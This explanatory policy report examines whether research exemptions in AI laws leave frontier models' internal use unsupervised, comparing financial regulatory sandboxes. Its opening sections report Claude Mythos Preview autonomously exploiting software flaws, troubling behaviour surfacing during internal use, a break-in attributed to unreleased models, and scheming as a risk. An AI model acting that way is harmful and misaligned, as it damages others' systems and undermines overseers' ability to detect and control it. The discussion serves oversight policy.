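# Whether testing exemptions for frontier AI research create gaps in oversight

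## Testing exemptions and what counts as a gap in oversight

A testing exemption is a rule that frees research, development or testing from duties that would otherwise apply. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) contain many such exemptions, and some laws reach a similar result by starting their duties only when a developer releases a model. Most of the work freed from these duties is harmless. The dispute concerns the few companies that build the most capable models. It is about whether exemptions that lawmakers wrote with laboratories in mind also cover what those companies do with a powerful model before they release it, or if they never release it.

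For example, on 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave its own staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 7 April, early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable. The company therefore arranged, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review before wide staff use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then decided against a general release and gave access to a few partners for defensive security work.

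Staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks by the time the document appeared. The online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company as saying that they used it "quite broadly", with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. A lawyer could describe those weeks either as research and development, which many AI laws exempt, or as a business using a working tool.

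Mythos Preview was at that time a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. Each law sets its own threshold for the term. The model's skill at breaking into software is a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or nobody controls it. Other examples would be helping to make biological weapons and automating AI research.

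Use by a developer's own staff is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development, when the system is not yet being used for work. Internal deployment can precede a public release or be permanent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) records that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only.

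### Supervised and automatic exemptions

A firm must apply for a supervised exemption, which a regulator grants with conditions. The best-studied examples are regulatory sandboxes in finance, which let selected firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed or tailored rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first in 2015, and more than fifty countries have followed. According to Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a review of the first ten years, the premise is that firms launch a product on a small scale, with less risk of enforcement, while the regulator watches and learns.

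An automatic exemption applies by force of law, without an application, an approval or a supervisor. The research exemptions in the major AI regulations are of this kind. The European Union's AI Act exempts certain research, testing and development before release. Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use" the technology without offering services to the public. Because it covers "use", the Chinese exemption includes internal deployment, and in this respect it goes further than the AI Act.

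The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) contains both kinds of exemption. It automatically exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A separate article calls on states to enable controlled environments where developers can test systems under the supervision of public authorities.

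The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* counts about thirty jurisdictions with supervised schemes for AI. The cases it describes are mostly products and services for the public, such as a French tool for jobseekers and a monitor for care homes. None involves a frontier developer's use of its own unreleased model. So the evidence on how exemptions perform comes largely from supervised schemes, while automatic exemptions cover most of the frontier work that worries people.

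Any exemption has four working parts, and the two kinds differ in each.

Entry rules determine who may use an exemption and for what. Applicants to a sandbox explain why they fit the scheme, so the regulator also learns that the activity exists. According to the Forum, a sandbox usually admits four to twenty organisations at a time. Under an automatic exemption, the developer decides for itself whether its work qualifies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the EU's rules, finds that the research exemption does not clearly exclude commercial work, so a firm could arrange its business to look like research.

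Limits cap the harm a test can do while the ordinary rules don't apply. They may restrict the number of customers, the size of the test or its length, which in sandboxes runs from about three months to two years. Automatic exemptions can also have limits, such as the Council of Europe's condition about human rights. But the developer is the first to judge whether its own test meets that condition, and is often the only one who knows the test is happening.

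Reporting gives the supervisor the facts it needs to stop a test that is going wrong and to improve the rules afterwards. Kenya's communications regulator, for example, requires firms in its sandbox to submit regular reports with performance measures. Under an automatic exemption, the developer usually does not have to report to anyone.

Exit is the point at which the exemption ends and the firm complies in full, gets new permission or stops. It is meant to keep a temporary allowance from becoming permanent. A sandbox has an end date, while an automatic exemption normally ends with an event, such as a public launch. The duties that follow can be demanding. The treaty's Explanatory Report, also from the Council of Europe (2024), states that a system which comes out of exempt research should in principle comply even in how it was designed and developed. But if exit depends on release, the exemption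 never ends for a model that stays inside the company. Under the Chinese measures, a developer could use such a model for years and remain exempt.

### Why lawmakers exempt research

A model on a test server has no customers and changes from week to week, so a full compliance file might be out of date within days. If each experiment carried the duties of a product launch, developers would run fewer experiments, including fewer of the tests that find faults before release. This is the most practical argument for exempting research, and it holds for most of the field.

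Freedom of inquiry is another reason to exempt research. Recital 25 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, lists the aims as supporting innovation, respecting freedom of science and not undermining research. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the Act protects researchers too little, because publishing a model alongside a scientific article, which is normal practice, may void the exemption and bring compliance duties and legal liability. On that view, academics with no compliance department are the most likely to suffer from a badly drawn exemption. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal deployment, accept that too narrow an exemption could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

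Safety research also has a case for exemption, because testers often need a model that will attempt a cyberattack to find out whether it can help with one. Developers keep helpful-only models, which are trained to comply without the usual refusals, for this purpose. Anthropic used one in its evaluations of Mythos Preview. A rule that treated every model without safeguards as a violation would first affect the people measuring the danger.

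The Future of Privacy Forum points out that start-ups and small firms may lack the money to wait out a long period of legal uncertainty. This is a good point about small firms, but it is weaker for frontier developers, which can pay for lawyers and already write long safety documents.

Supporters of sandboxes mention learning more than any other benefit, but how much regulators learn depends heavily on the kind of exemption. France's data protection authority worked with the public employment service on its generative AI tool, then recommended standard prompts and filters to keep sensitive personal data out. In Utah, a sandbox programme on mental health led to a law on chatbots. Officials in both places learned something because they were directly involved. Under an automatic exemption, the developer may learn a great deal while the regulator learns nothing. The evidence is thin even for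 sandboxes. Allen found that the available studies measure whether participating firms raised money and obtained patents, not whether regulation improved or the public gained.

### When an exemption leaves a gap

An oversight gap is risky activity that a law aims at but that no outside body can both learn of and act on in time. Many exemptions leave no such gap. Three questions separate the cases:

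1. Does the activity carry a risk that the law aims at?
2. Is it exempt, or do its duties begin only later?
3. Is there no other rule that lets an outside body learn of it and act in time?

A gap exists only if all three answers are yes.

A university group that trains a small model to sort pictures of galaxies is exempt in most places, which does no harm because the work carries none of the dangers that AI laws address. The first question also sets aside risks that lawmakers never tried to cover, because the exemption did not cause that omission, though it may be a mistake. For frontier models, the answer to that question is often yes. Kwon and Casper note that California's law on frontier AI targets loss of human control over a model, and that a proposed federal act would have evaluators look for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. Both dangers can arise before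 a model is released. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mythos Preview is a milder example. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, during monitored internal use.

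The second question covers both outright exemptions, like China's, and duties that start late. California and New York, for instance, require a public transparency report when a developer makes a frontier model available to a third party, so they don't require one for a model that no third party can use. Sometimes the answer is uncertain. Pistillo reviews the arguments on each side and concludes that whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is "an open question". A company and a regulator can therefore read the same article in opposite ways until the question is settled.

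Most of the hard cases depend on the third question. The same two American states also require large developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, so officials can learn about an activity through one duty even when it falls outside another. Whether the summaries give officials enough information, and soon enough, is a separate question. Kwon and Casper think current laws fall short on internal deployment because their scope is unclear, assessments cover only a single moment, and regulators lack information.

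Learning about a model and being able to act on that knowledge are separate requirements. People can learn about an unreleased model from a newspaper without anyone gaining the power to inspect it. Conversely, the proposed federal act would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the department would first have to know which developer to ask. Voluntary disclosure helps, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations. The test is about rules because a less forthcoming company could decline to disclose.

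An exemption from an AI law seldom frees a company from other laws. Recital 25 of the AI Act requires exempt research to follow other applicable EU law and recognised ethical standards, and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report makes the same point about human rights and domestic law. Similarly, a sandbox waiver from Utah gives no protection against liability in California or under federal law. So a company that damages someone else's network during an exempt test may still have to pay for the damage, staff who break into computers may still be committing a crime, and a developer that handles personal data must normally still follow data protection rules.

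These laws can prevent some damage. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care, and data protection authorities can intervene before anyone suffers harm. But the laws don't cover every risk. Data protection law applies to personal data, and a model's ability to attack a power grid may involve none. Liability requires a victim who can trace the injury to the developer, and it deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Criminal investigators usually need some sign of an offence before they start. For modest harms that money can repair, these laws may be enough, and a new duty to report every experiment would add little. The case for relying on them is much weaker for a model that escapes control or for stolen weights, which no court order can reliably bring back.

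Incident reporting has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Kwon and Casper observe that it lets regulators learn about failures but not about the normal operations that came before. They contrast AI with American drug regulation, where companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing and results as it proceeds, and with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. Most AI experiments are nothing like a drug trial, and few people would want an inspector in every computer science department. But in both systems, the regulator knows who is doing the dangerous work before it begins.

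## How firms enter financial sandboxes and what the tests show

This principle came to the financial regulatory sandbox from medicine. Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, based the idea on clinical trials, according to Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, began taking applications to its sandbox in June 2016. That sandbox is the most closely studied, so it shows most clearly what a firm must do before testing under a supervised exemption.

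The FCA's sandbox is also less of an exemption than its reputation suggests. In a 2022 guide, the FCA wrote that the sandbox is "not a regulatory exempt space" and offers no bespoke set of rules. A firm that wants to carry out a regulated activity must get the FCA's authorisation before the test starts, just as it would outside the sandbox. Within the sandbox, however, the FCA scales its requirements to a small test and helps the firm meet them.

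### From application to test

A firm applies by explaining its product, proposing a testing plan and saying what help it wants. The FCA applies five criteria. The product must be intended for the UK financial market, be genuinely innovative, and benefit consumers without exposing them to undue risk. The firm must need the sandbox, for example because its product fits the existing rules badly, and it must be ready to test. As evidence of readiness, the FCA generally expects a working version of the product, and most firms will already have recruited a core team, raised the money for the test and signed up their business partners. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, inadequate safeguards for customers, or no means of compensating them, count against an applicant.

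Applicants hear back within two or three weeks. A firm that looks eligible then refines its testing plan with FCA staff, and enters the sandbox only when both sides have agreed on it. Each firm has a case officer, who explains how the rules apply to it, brings in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA and follows the test. The case officer therefore knows what the firm plans to do before the first customer signs up, and the limits are already in writing.

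In the sandbox's first year, the FCA's most common tool was the restricted authorisation, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). This licence covers only the activities in the testing plan and may limit the volume of business or the number or type of customers. The firm pays the same fee as for a full licence and must raise whatever capital its business model requires. The FCA can also waive particular rules, give a firm individual guidance, or issue a "no enforcement action" letter. The waivers and letters come closest to a true exemption, but most start-ups in the first year needed the restricted licence.

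Tests usually last up to six months. Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA also adds safeguards to suit the product. For example, several firms wanted to send money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back, and the FCA often made them guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest. It had to hold extra capital in case it could not find buyers. Firms testing automated financial advice usually needed a qualified adviser to check the software's recommendations. In one of these tests, customers received their report at once but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

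These measures protect customers and can also produce information. When a human adviser corrects an automated recommendation, the customer avoids bad advice and the firm learns where its algorithm goes wrong. But a test with a refund guarantee or a human check shows only how the product performs with that protection, and the firm may later want to sell the product without it.

The FCA does not allow sandbox tests of deposit taking, insurance underwriting or the operation of certain trading venues, because these services and the rules for them are too complex. In the first year, some firms hoped to underwrite insurance during their tests but could not meet the initial requirements for insurers. They could instead act as intermediaries and leave the underwriting to an established company. The British record therefore provides little evidence of how sandbox testing would work in the most heavily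 regulated parts of finance.

### How many firms get through

In its first year the sandbox ran two rounds and received 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50 firms, and 41 of them had tested or were testing when it published its review in October 2017. The other nine never started, for reasons that included failing to secure agreements with partners. Some firms could not test as planned because banks refused to give them accounts. The FCA could not easily fix this, because a sandbox can relax a regulator's own requirements but cannot make other companies do business with a start-up.

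Entry has since become harder. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its innovation services, reports that the sandbox had received 629 applications and accepted 172, or 27%, by the end of 2023. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, published in 2026, has the latest figures. In 2025 the sandbox and a sister service that gives advice on the rules received 194 applications in total, 49% of them for the sandbox. The sandbox accepted 13% of its applications, or about a dozen out of roughly 95.

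Start-ups with fewer than ten employees made up 87% of applicants to the two services. The FCA often rejects products that have become conventional, such as ordinary budgeting apps, and points those firms to its normal licensing process. It also turns down proposals to trade assets as digital tokens when the firm has no suitable testing plan or cannot explain how customers would benefit within the time allowed.

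Firms accepted into a sandbox do not always go on to test. Only 44% of the wholesale finance firms (those that do not deal directly with retail customers) accepted by the end of 2023 did so. For firms that wanted to issue investment funds as digital tokens, the figure was 25%. The number of admitted firms therefore overstates how much testing a regulator has observed.

Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reported on a survey of current and former sandbox participants by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance. Most found the authorisation process daunting, and the burden falls hardest on small firms without lawyers. The ordinary rules still apply to a rejected firm, so it has to get a full licence, change its product or stay out of the market. Strict entry can therefore hold back useful products, but it does not by itself create a gap in supervision.

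### What the tests found

The tests produced useful commercial and technical results. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, the fastest took about two minutes, and the firm's rate beat the best alternative by 5% to 50%. The same group of tests also revealed problems that would matter more at full scale, including swings in the currencies' value and uncertainty about how long a transfer would take. In another test, a bank's customers who used a new savings tool saved significantly more than a comparison group. About a third of the firms that tested in the first round substantially changed their business models before a wider launch.

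The evidence on safety is weaker. The FCA reported that every test had kept to its standard safeguards and that one firm had used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. This is encouraging, but the FCA was assessing its own scheme, and its review gives no count of complaints or customer losses. Most of the review's indicators of success concern speed to market, investment and the number of tests. Allen points out that three of the review's four objectives mainly benefit the innovators.

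Independent economists have looked more closely at whether entry helps firms. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used a commercial database of investment deals from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. By then 375 firms had applied to the British sandbox and 118 had entered, in five rounds. The economists removed firms that had missing data or belonged to large companies, which left a main sample of 56.

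Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, the economists could compare the change in each firm's fundraising after entry with the change over the same period among firms that would enter in a later round. The FCA eventually accepted all of these firms, so the comparison removes much of the difference between the firms it accepts and those it rejects. As a check, the economists also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 financial technology firms that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry, stage of business and chief executive's sex.

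Both comparisons produced nearly the same result. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox, which the economists estimated at roughly $700,000 over two years. In an average quarter, a firm in the sample had a 6.1% chance of raising any money, and entry increased that chance by about three percentage points, or about half its original level. The effect was strongest in the first year and faded after about two years.

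Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive. By early 2022 about 75% were still operating, compared with about 60% of the matched firms, and a significant gap remained after the economists adjusted for the firms' characteristics. A sandbox firm's average chance of obtaining a patent in any quarter roughly doubled, from 0.8% before entry to 1.64% afterwards, but in a sample of this size that amounts to only a few extra patents.

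Selection makes these results harder to interpret. The FCA looks for firms with a new product, a team and funding, and such firms would probably do better than average even without a sandbox. Matching firms on age and location does not account for the quality of their ideas or people. This matters most for the survival figures, which compare entrants only with firms that never entered. The funding estimates are more reliable, although a firm might still have applied just as its prospects were improving, or delayed raising money until it was accepted. The economists found no sign that early and late entrants had been on different paths beforehand, but they caution that entry is not random.

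It is also unclear why investors responded. The sandbox may have helped firms understand the rules and given investors better information about the firms. In support of this, the economists found larger effects for young and small firms, for foreign and first-time investors, and for firms whose chief executive had no background in financial law. But they also accept that selection may serve as a "stamp of approval". Investors who know little about a firm would presumably value such a stamp most, so the larger effect among foreign investors fits both explanations. The timing also fits both, since average funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test would still have been under way. At least some investors were therefore responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm and could not yet have known the result of the test.

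The study by Cornelli and colleagues does not measure harm to customers or the quality of regulation, which Allen found to be true of such studies in general. Cornelli and colleagues say that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability, and that their results do not show sandboxes to be good for society overall. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found signs of benefits beyond the participating firms, but it is also a study of the industry. Allen raises the opposite possibility, that the state is favoring some firms and putting competitors outside the sandbox at a disadvantage.

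### What supervision costs the regulator

For oversight, the more important result of a sandbox is what the regulator learns and the resources it spends to learn it. The broadest early evidence comes from *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a review by the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance (UNSGSA) and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The review draws on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts in over 20 countries.

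The review found that regulators could settle most of the questions behind sandbox applications without a live test. In its main example, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, gave guidance to 140 organisations interested in its sandbox. Forty applied, and about 30 of those withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox. Often a firm only wanted to know whether a rule applied to it, which a conversation could settle.

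Ordinary advice also reaches many more firms. By 2019, all the world's financial sandboxes together had supported only about 100 firms, while a single advice office run by two Dutch regulators had answered questions from around 600. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a live test yields far more detail than an answer to a query, but they suggest that a regulator should reserve live tests for questions that only real use can answer.

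Malaysian law required companies to check a new customer's identity in person, which made it hard to open accounts online, especially in rural areas. The central bank let the money-transfer company WorldRemit try remote checks under its supervision. It was satisfied with the results and changed the rules so that all money-transfer companies could identify customers from a selfie and other remote checks. Supporters of sandboxes hope supervised tests will lead to this kind of general rule change.

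Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed to develop and run a sandbox. One developing country had already spent 18 months on the design alone. One advanced economy had the equivalent of ten full-time staff on its sandbox, while another regulator had one full-time employee and achieved little. About a quarter of regulators appeared to have launched a sandbox without first checking whether it was feasible or whether anyone wanted it, although the review describes that evidence as anecdotal. A separate survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a group that works on financial services for poor people, drew responses from agencies in 28 countries. The possible cost is in the title of CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*.

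A regulator can supervise exempted tests closely only if it has enough case officers who understand the products. If applications outgrow its staff, it can admit fewer firms, make them wait longer or watch each one less carefully. The first two frustrate firms, but the third is worse for oversight because the scheme would still look supervised from outside.

### When a test crosses borders

Sandbox tests are harder to start when several regulators have to agree. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), an international group of financial regulators, tried to create a sandbox where firms could test in several countries at once. Its first pilot, in 2019, drew 44 applications. Eight firms went on to plan a test, but GFIN later reported that none could start because none had produced a plan that satisfied every country involved.

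The network then simplified the procedure. Firms could apply to all participating regulators with one form, and each firm had a lead regulator as its single point of contact. According to GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022), 23 regulators took part in the next round and received 38 applications. Nine firms reached the planning stage, and two ran live tests in the second half of 2021.

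Both tests involved tools for regulators. Bedrock AI's software searched company documents for signs of trouble such as misconduct, and Canadian regulators tried it on sample documents. The other firm, Business Reporting – Advisory Group, developed a reporting template for environmental and social risks. The regulators found both useful, but neither test involved offering a new financial product to customers in several countries, which is when cross-border supervision would be hardest.

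The main problem, even with better paperwork, was that a firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose, and those criteria differed widely. Some regulators required a licence or a licensed local partner, which many applicants did not have. Some firms had named more than a dozen regulators without preparing for each one's requirements. The network had said from the start that it would not try to harmonise the rules. Allen notes that there has been no later round and sees this as a reason for pessimism about cross-border sandboxes.

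### Entry without an application

One response to these costs is to let firms in without examining each one. UNSGSA and CCAF observe that lighter licensing rules for small or low-risk businesses can reduce costs for a whole class of firms, while a sandbox helps only the few it admits. Singapore took a partial step with Sandbox Express, which offers ready-made test conditions so that the regulator can approve low-risk experiments faster. Australia and Switzerland, which the review lists as having working sandboxes, went further and wrote exemptions that firms could use without approval.

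Australia introduced its licensing exemption for financial technology in December 2016. A firm that met the conditions could test certain services for 12 months without the usual licence. It had to notify the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's markets regulator, but did not have to wait for a decision on the merits of its product. The exemption covered services such as advising on or arranging simple products, but not issuing them. A firm could serve no more than 100 retail customers, with limits on how much each could put at risk, and the total exposure of all its customers could not exceed five million Australian dollars. It also had to have arrangements for compensation and for resolving disputes.

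Only a handful of firms used the exemption in its first year. Its narrow scope is a likely reason, since it offered little to a business that wanted to issue a new product or needed more than 100 customers to prove its idea. In September 2020 the Australian government replaced it with a broader version that lasts up to 24 months and covers more services. The new version is also closer to a supervised exemption, because a firm must show that its service is innovative and likely to benefit the public, and ASIC has 30 days to consider the notification before the test begins.

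Switzerland's allowance is simpler. Taking deposits from the public normally requires a banking licence, but since August 2017 a firm has been able to hold up to one million Swiss francs in deposits without one. It does not have to apply to the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), or even notify it. The firm can have any number of depositors, and the allowance has no end date. The firm must warn depositors in advance that FINMA does not supervise it and that deposit insurance does not cover their money. It also may not lend the deposits out at a higher rate of interest, as a bank does. A firm that goes over the limit must tell FINMA within ten days and apply for a licence within 30.

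The Swiss design costs the state almost nothing to run, favours no particular applicant, and limits the deposits at risk in any one firm to an amount that a national financial system can easily absorb. Depositors could still lose all the money they deposited. Because the cap applies to each firm, the total at risk depends on how many firms use the allowance, and there is no register from which to count them.

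The same feature makes it hard to judge how well firms comply. FINMA would normally learn of a breach from the firm itself, a customer complaint or an investigation. A firm that exceeded the limit without reporting it might go unnoticed for a long time, so a short list of known breaches would be weak evidence that firms obey the rule. The Australian regulator was better placed because it at least had the name of every firm that had given notice.

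These two schemes are the nearest financial counterparts to the automatic research exemptions in AI law, because firms judge for themselves whether they qualify. The Swiss allowance is the closer of the two, since it also requires no notification and has no fixed end date. But both countries set numerical limits on the exemption, so an outsider with a firm's accounts could check whether it had stayed within them. AI research exemptions typically set no comparable limit on how much harm an exempt activity could do.

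## How firms leave financial sandboxes

Unlike the Swiss deposit allowance, sandbox tests are supposed to end. Most firms hope to leave with full authorisation, an ordinary licence without the limits of the test. Sometimes the regulator changes the rule for everyone, as Malaysia's central bank did with remote identity checks, so the firm no longer needs special treatment. The regulator can also postpone the exit by extending the relief. A firm may withdraw because its product failed or the conditions no longer suit it, and occasionally a regulator orders the business to close.

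Extensions matter most for oversight because a series of them can turn a test into a lasting arrangement that nobody approved as such. By contrast, a licence or a general rule puts the firm under permanent supervision, and closure stops the activity.

The bicycle insurer Laka left the British sandbox as its designers intended. Laka charges its customers at the end of each month according to the claims it has settled. For the test, the FCA gave it a restricted authorisation, and Laka capped the monthly charge so that customers knew the most they could pay. In *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), the FCA reported that Laka now had an unrestricted authorisation and was selling on a larger scale.

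### What the British exit figures measure

The best-known figure on exits comes from the FCA, which reported in October 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in its sandbox's first cohort were continuing towards a wider launch. ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox [2024]* (2024), a profile of the scheme by a British business group, still listed this figure as evidence of impact seven years later.

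The 90% figure covers only firms that completed a test. Only 75% of the firms accepted into the first cohort did, so about two thirds of those accepted were heading for a launch. The FCA later put the cohort at 24 companies, so roughly 18 finished and 16 carried on towards a launch. With so few firms, one changing its plans would move the 90% figure by more than five percentage points.

"Continuing towards" a launch also describes an intention, which the FCA recorded within months of the tests. It does not mean that a firm had launched or had a full licence. On licences, the FCA said only that most firms with a restricted authorisation had gone on to obtain a full one. The figure also does not cover what happened to customers after the limits ended, when many more people could buy the product. Each firm must give the FCA a final report on its results and next steps before it leaves, so the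 regulator probably knows much more than it has published in these percentages.

By April 2019, 47 firms had completed tests and another 63 were testing or preparing to. The FCA found that 76% of the first cohort were still active in the UK after about two years, compared with 57% of the firms it had rejected for that cohort. This agrees with the survival gap Cornelli and colleagues later found, but selection weakens both comparisons. The FCA had also issued 41 restricted licences or changes to existing licences for sandbox tests, but it did not report how many firms later obtained an unrestricted licence.

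Survival is a poor measure of a testing scheme, because a firm with a harmful product can survive for years, and a firm that closes after finding no demand for its product has still learned what the test was meant to show.

More recent data are less informative about exits. The FCA's 2026 report gives the number of applications and acceptances but not what happened to firms after testing. A later version of the ScaleUp Institute's profile of the FCA sandbox replaces the 90% figure with 60%, the share of firms that made "positive progress" after completing a test. Such progress can mean launching a product, but also finding a partner, raising money or winning industry recognition.

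Some firms return to the sandbox after finishing a test. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer, tested there in 2022–23 and entered again in 2026. This is reasonable, since a revised product can raise new questions. But the published statistics do not distinguish between finishing a test and leaving the sandbox for good.

### Canadian waivers that outlasted the sandbox

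Canada has the best-documented case of firms leaving a sandbox mainly in name. *Sandbox Fictions*, by University of Ottawa law professor Douglas Sarro, examines how Canadian securities regulators handled online platforms where people trade and store cryptoassets. Each province and territory has its own regulator, and they coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA).

Sarro's legal case study examines the terms regulators set for individual platforms, what they said publicly, and what they tolerated in practice. It covers one industry and has no comparison group, so it can't show how customers would have fared if regulators had applied ordinary rules from the start.

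Broad prohibitions in securities law already covered the platforms' business, which gave them a reason to enter the sandbox. Regulators admitted them using an existing power to waive or modify rules for individual firms, and kept using it after the platforms had nominally left. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers.

The waivers' terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation, and they did not always reflect what regulators allowed in practice. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers try to keep their value steady against a currency such as the dollar, even though they had said publicly that this went against the waivers' terms.

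Official records show that the practice has continued. Newton Crypto first received "time-limited" relief in August 2022. According to FCAA's *2025 Exemptions* (2025), a list kept by Saskatchewan's financial regulator, Newton renewed the relief in March 2024 and again in March 2025, when it needed 12 more months to become a full investment dealer. FCNB's *Registered Crypto Asset Trading Platforms*, the equivalent list for New Brunswick, shows another decision in March 2026, with Newton still in the restricted category. Becoming an investment dealer does not end the need for relief, since all 12 platforms on the New Brunswick list have individual exemptions, including the six that are investment dealers.

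Granting relief firm by firm also creates more paperwork. FCAA's *2026 Exemptions* (2026) lists separate decisions for five platforms in August and September 2026, each adding the token Solana to the cryptoassets exempt from certain investment limits. One general rule could have made this change for all five.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *In the Matter of Fidelity Clearing Canada ULC* (2026), a decision that applies across the country, opens by citing general guidance for the industry. Yet the decision itself is a time-limited extension for one company, which first received crypto relief in November 2021. Repeated decisions for a single firm also occur outside crypto trading. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions* lists AngelList, an online venture capital platform, with an original decision in 2016 and amended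 ones in 2018, 2019 and 2023.

Sarro's other main finding is that regulators tended to act when a risk resembled one they knew from the traditional securities business, or after it had hurt customers badly enough to draw public attention to their apparent inaction, although a sandbox is meant to help them spot new dangers early. In February 2023, for example, the CSA demanded stricter commitments from platforms, such as keeping client assets separate and limiting leverage. It did so after a series of platforms became insolvent in 2022, according to FXStreet's *New Canadian rules for crypto trading platforms leave little room for stablecoins* (2023).

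The regulators can answer that they reduced the most important risk. The collapses of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX in 2019 and of FTX in 2022 showed how much customers can lose when a platform's managers steal their assets or fail to safeguard them. Sarro credits the Canadian regulators with reducing that risk. This success fits the pattern of acting on familiar risks, since safekeeping of client assets is an old problem in the securities business. But a familiar risk can still be the largest, and a regulator with limited staff has good reason to deal with it first.

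Exempting firms individually also has practical benefits. McCarthy Tétrault's *CIRO Exemptive Relief in 2025* (2026) found exemptions granted by the body that oversees Canadian investment dealers most useful where other safeguards could achieve a rule's purpose. Regulators can also revise a waiver faster than a regulation, which helps when the product keeps changing.

The platforms were always supervised. They had to register, and regulators could attach new terms at each renewal. But customers and competitors had no single set of rules to consult, and regulators could keep putting off deciding what the permanent rules should be. In July 2026, for example, the Ontario commission gave a company called zerohash individual relief to trade stablecoins without registering in Canada. According to *Trading in Stablecoins in Canada*, a note on the decision by the law firm Blakes, firms that relied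 on an exemption from registration had until then generally used one based on published rules.

Sarro asks sandbox designers to decide in advance how regulators will monitor a product after it leaves the sandbox and when they must replace individual waivers with general rules. He also argues against giving a sandbox its own goal of promoting innovation. Regulators could instead use it to test new ways of meeting their ordinary goals, including consumer protection.

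### Upstart's early exit

In Canada, the regulatory relief lasted longer than planned. In the United States, the lender Upstart gave up its relief early after a regulator asked for time to examine a change to Upstart's software.

Upstart's platform, which it markets as artificial intelligence, assesses loan applicants and prices loans for partner banks. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave the company a no-action letter, agreeing not to bring charges that its underwriting algorithm broke fair lending law. The Bureau issued a second letter in November 2020. In 2021 Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB.

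In return for this protection, Upstart had to tell the Bureau about significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022 it told the Bureau that it planned to add many new variables, and the Bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, so the letter would expire on 30 May. The Bureau terminated the letter on 8 June.

The Bureau's announcement says that termination let Upstart change its model without "CFPB review and approval". The order is more restrained. According to the summary in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), Upstart asked for a shorter term so that it could respond promptly to market changes, and the Bureau treated this as a request for termination. Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022)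 says the company wanted to keep its models accurate during significant economic change.

Upstart wanted to change its model without waiting for the Bureau. It had announced the changes itself, and there is no sign that it wanted to hide them. Both sides had a reasonable case. A credit model built on data from calm years can misjudge borrowers when prices and interest rates jump, and each month of delay then leads to more bad decisions. But a new variable can act as a stand-in for race or sex, and a reviewer needs time to find out whether it does.

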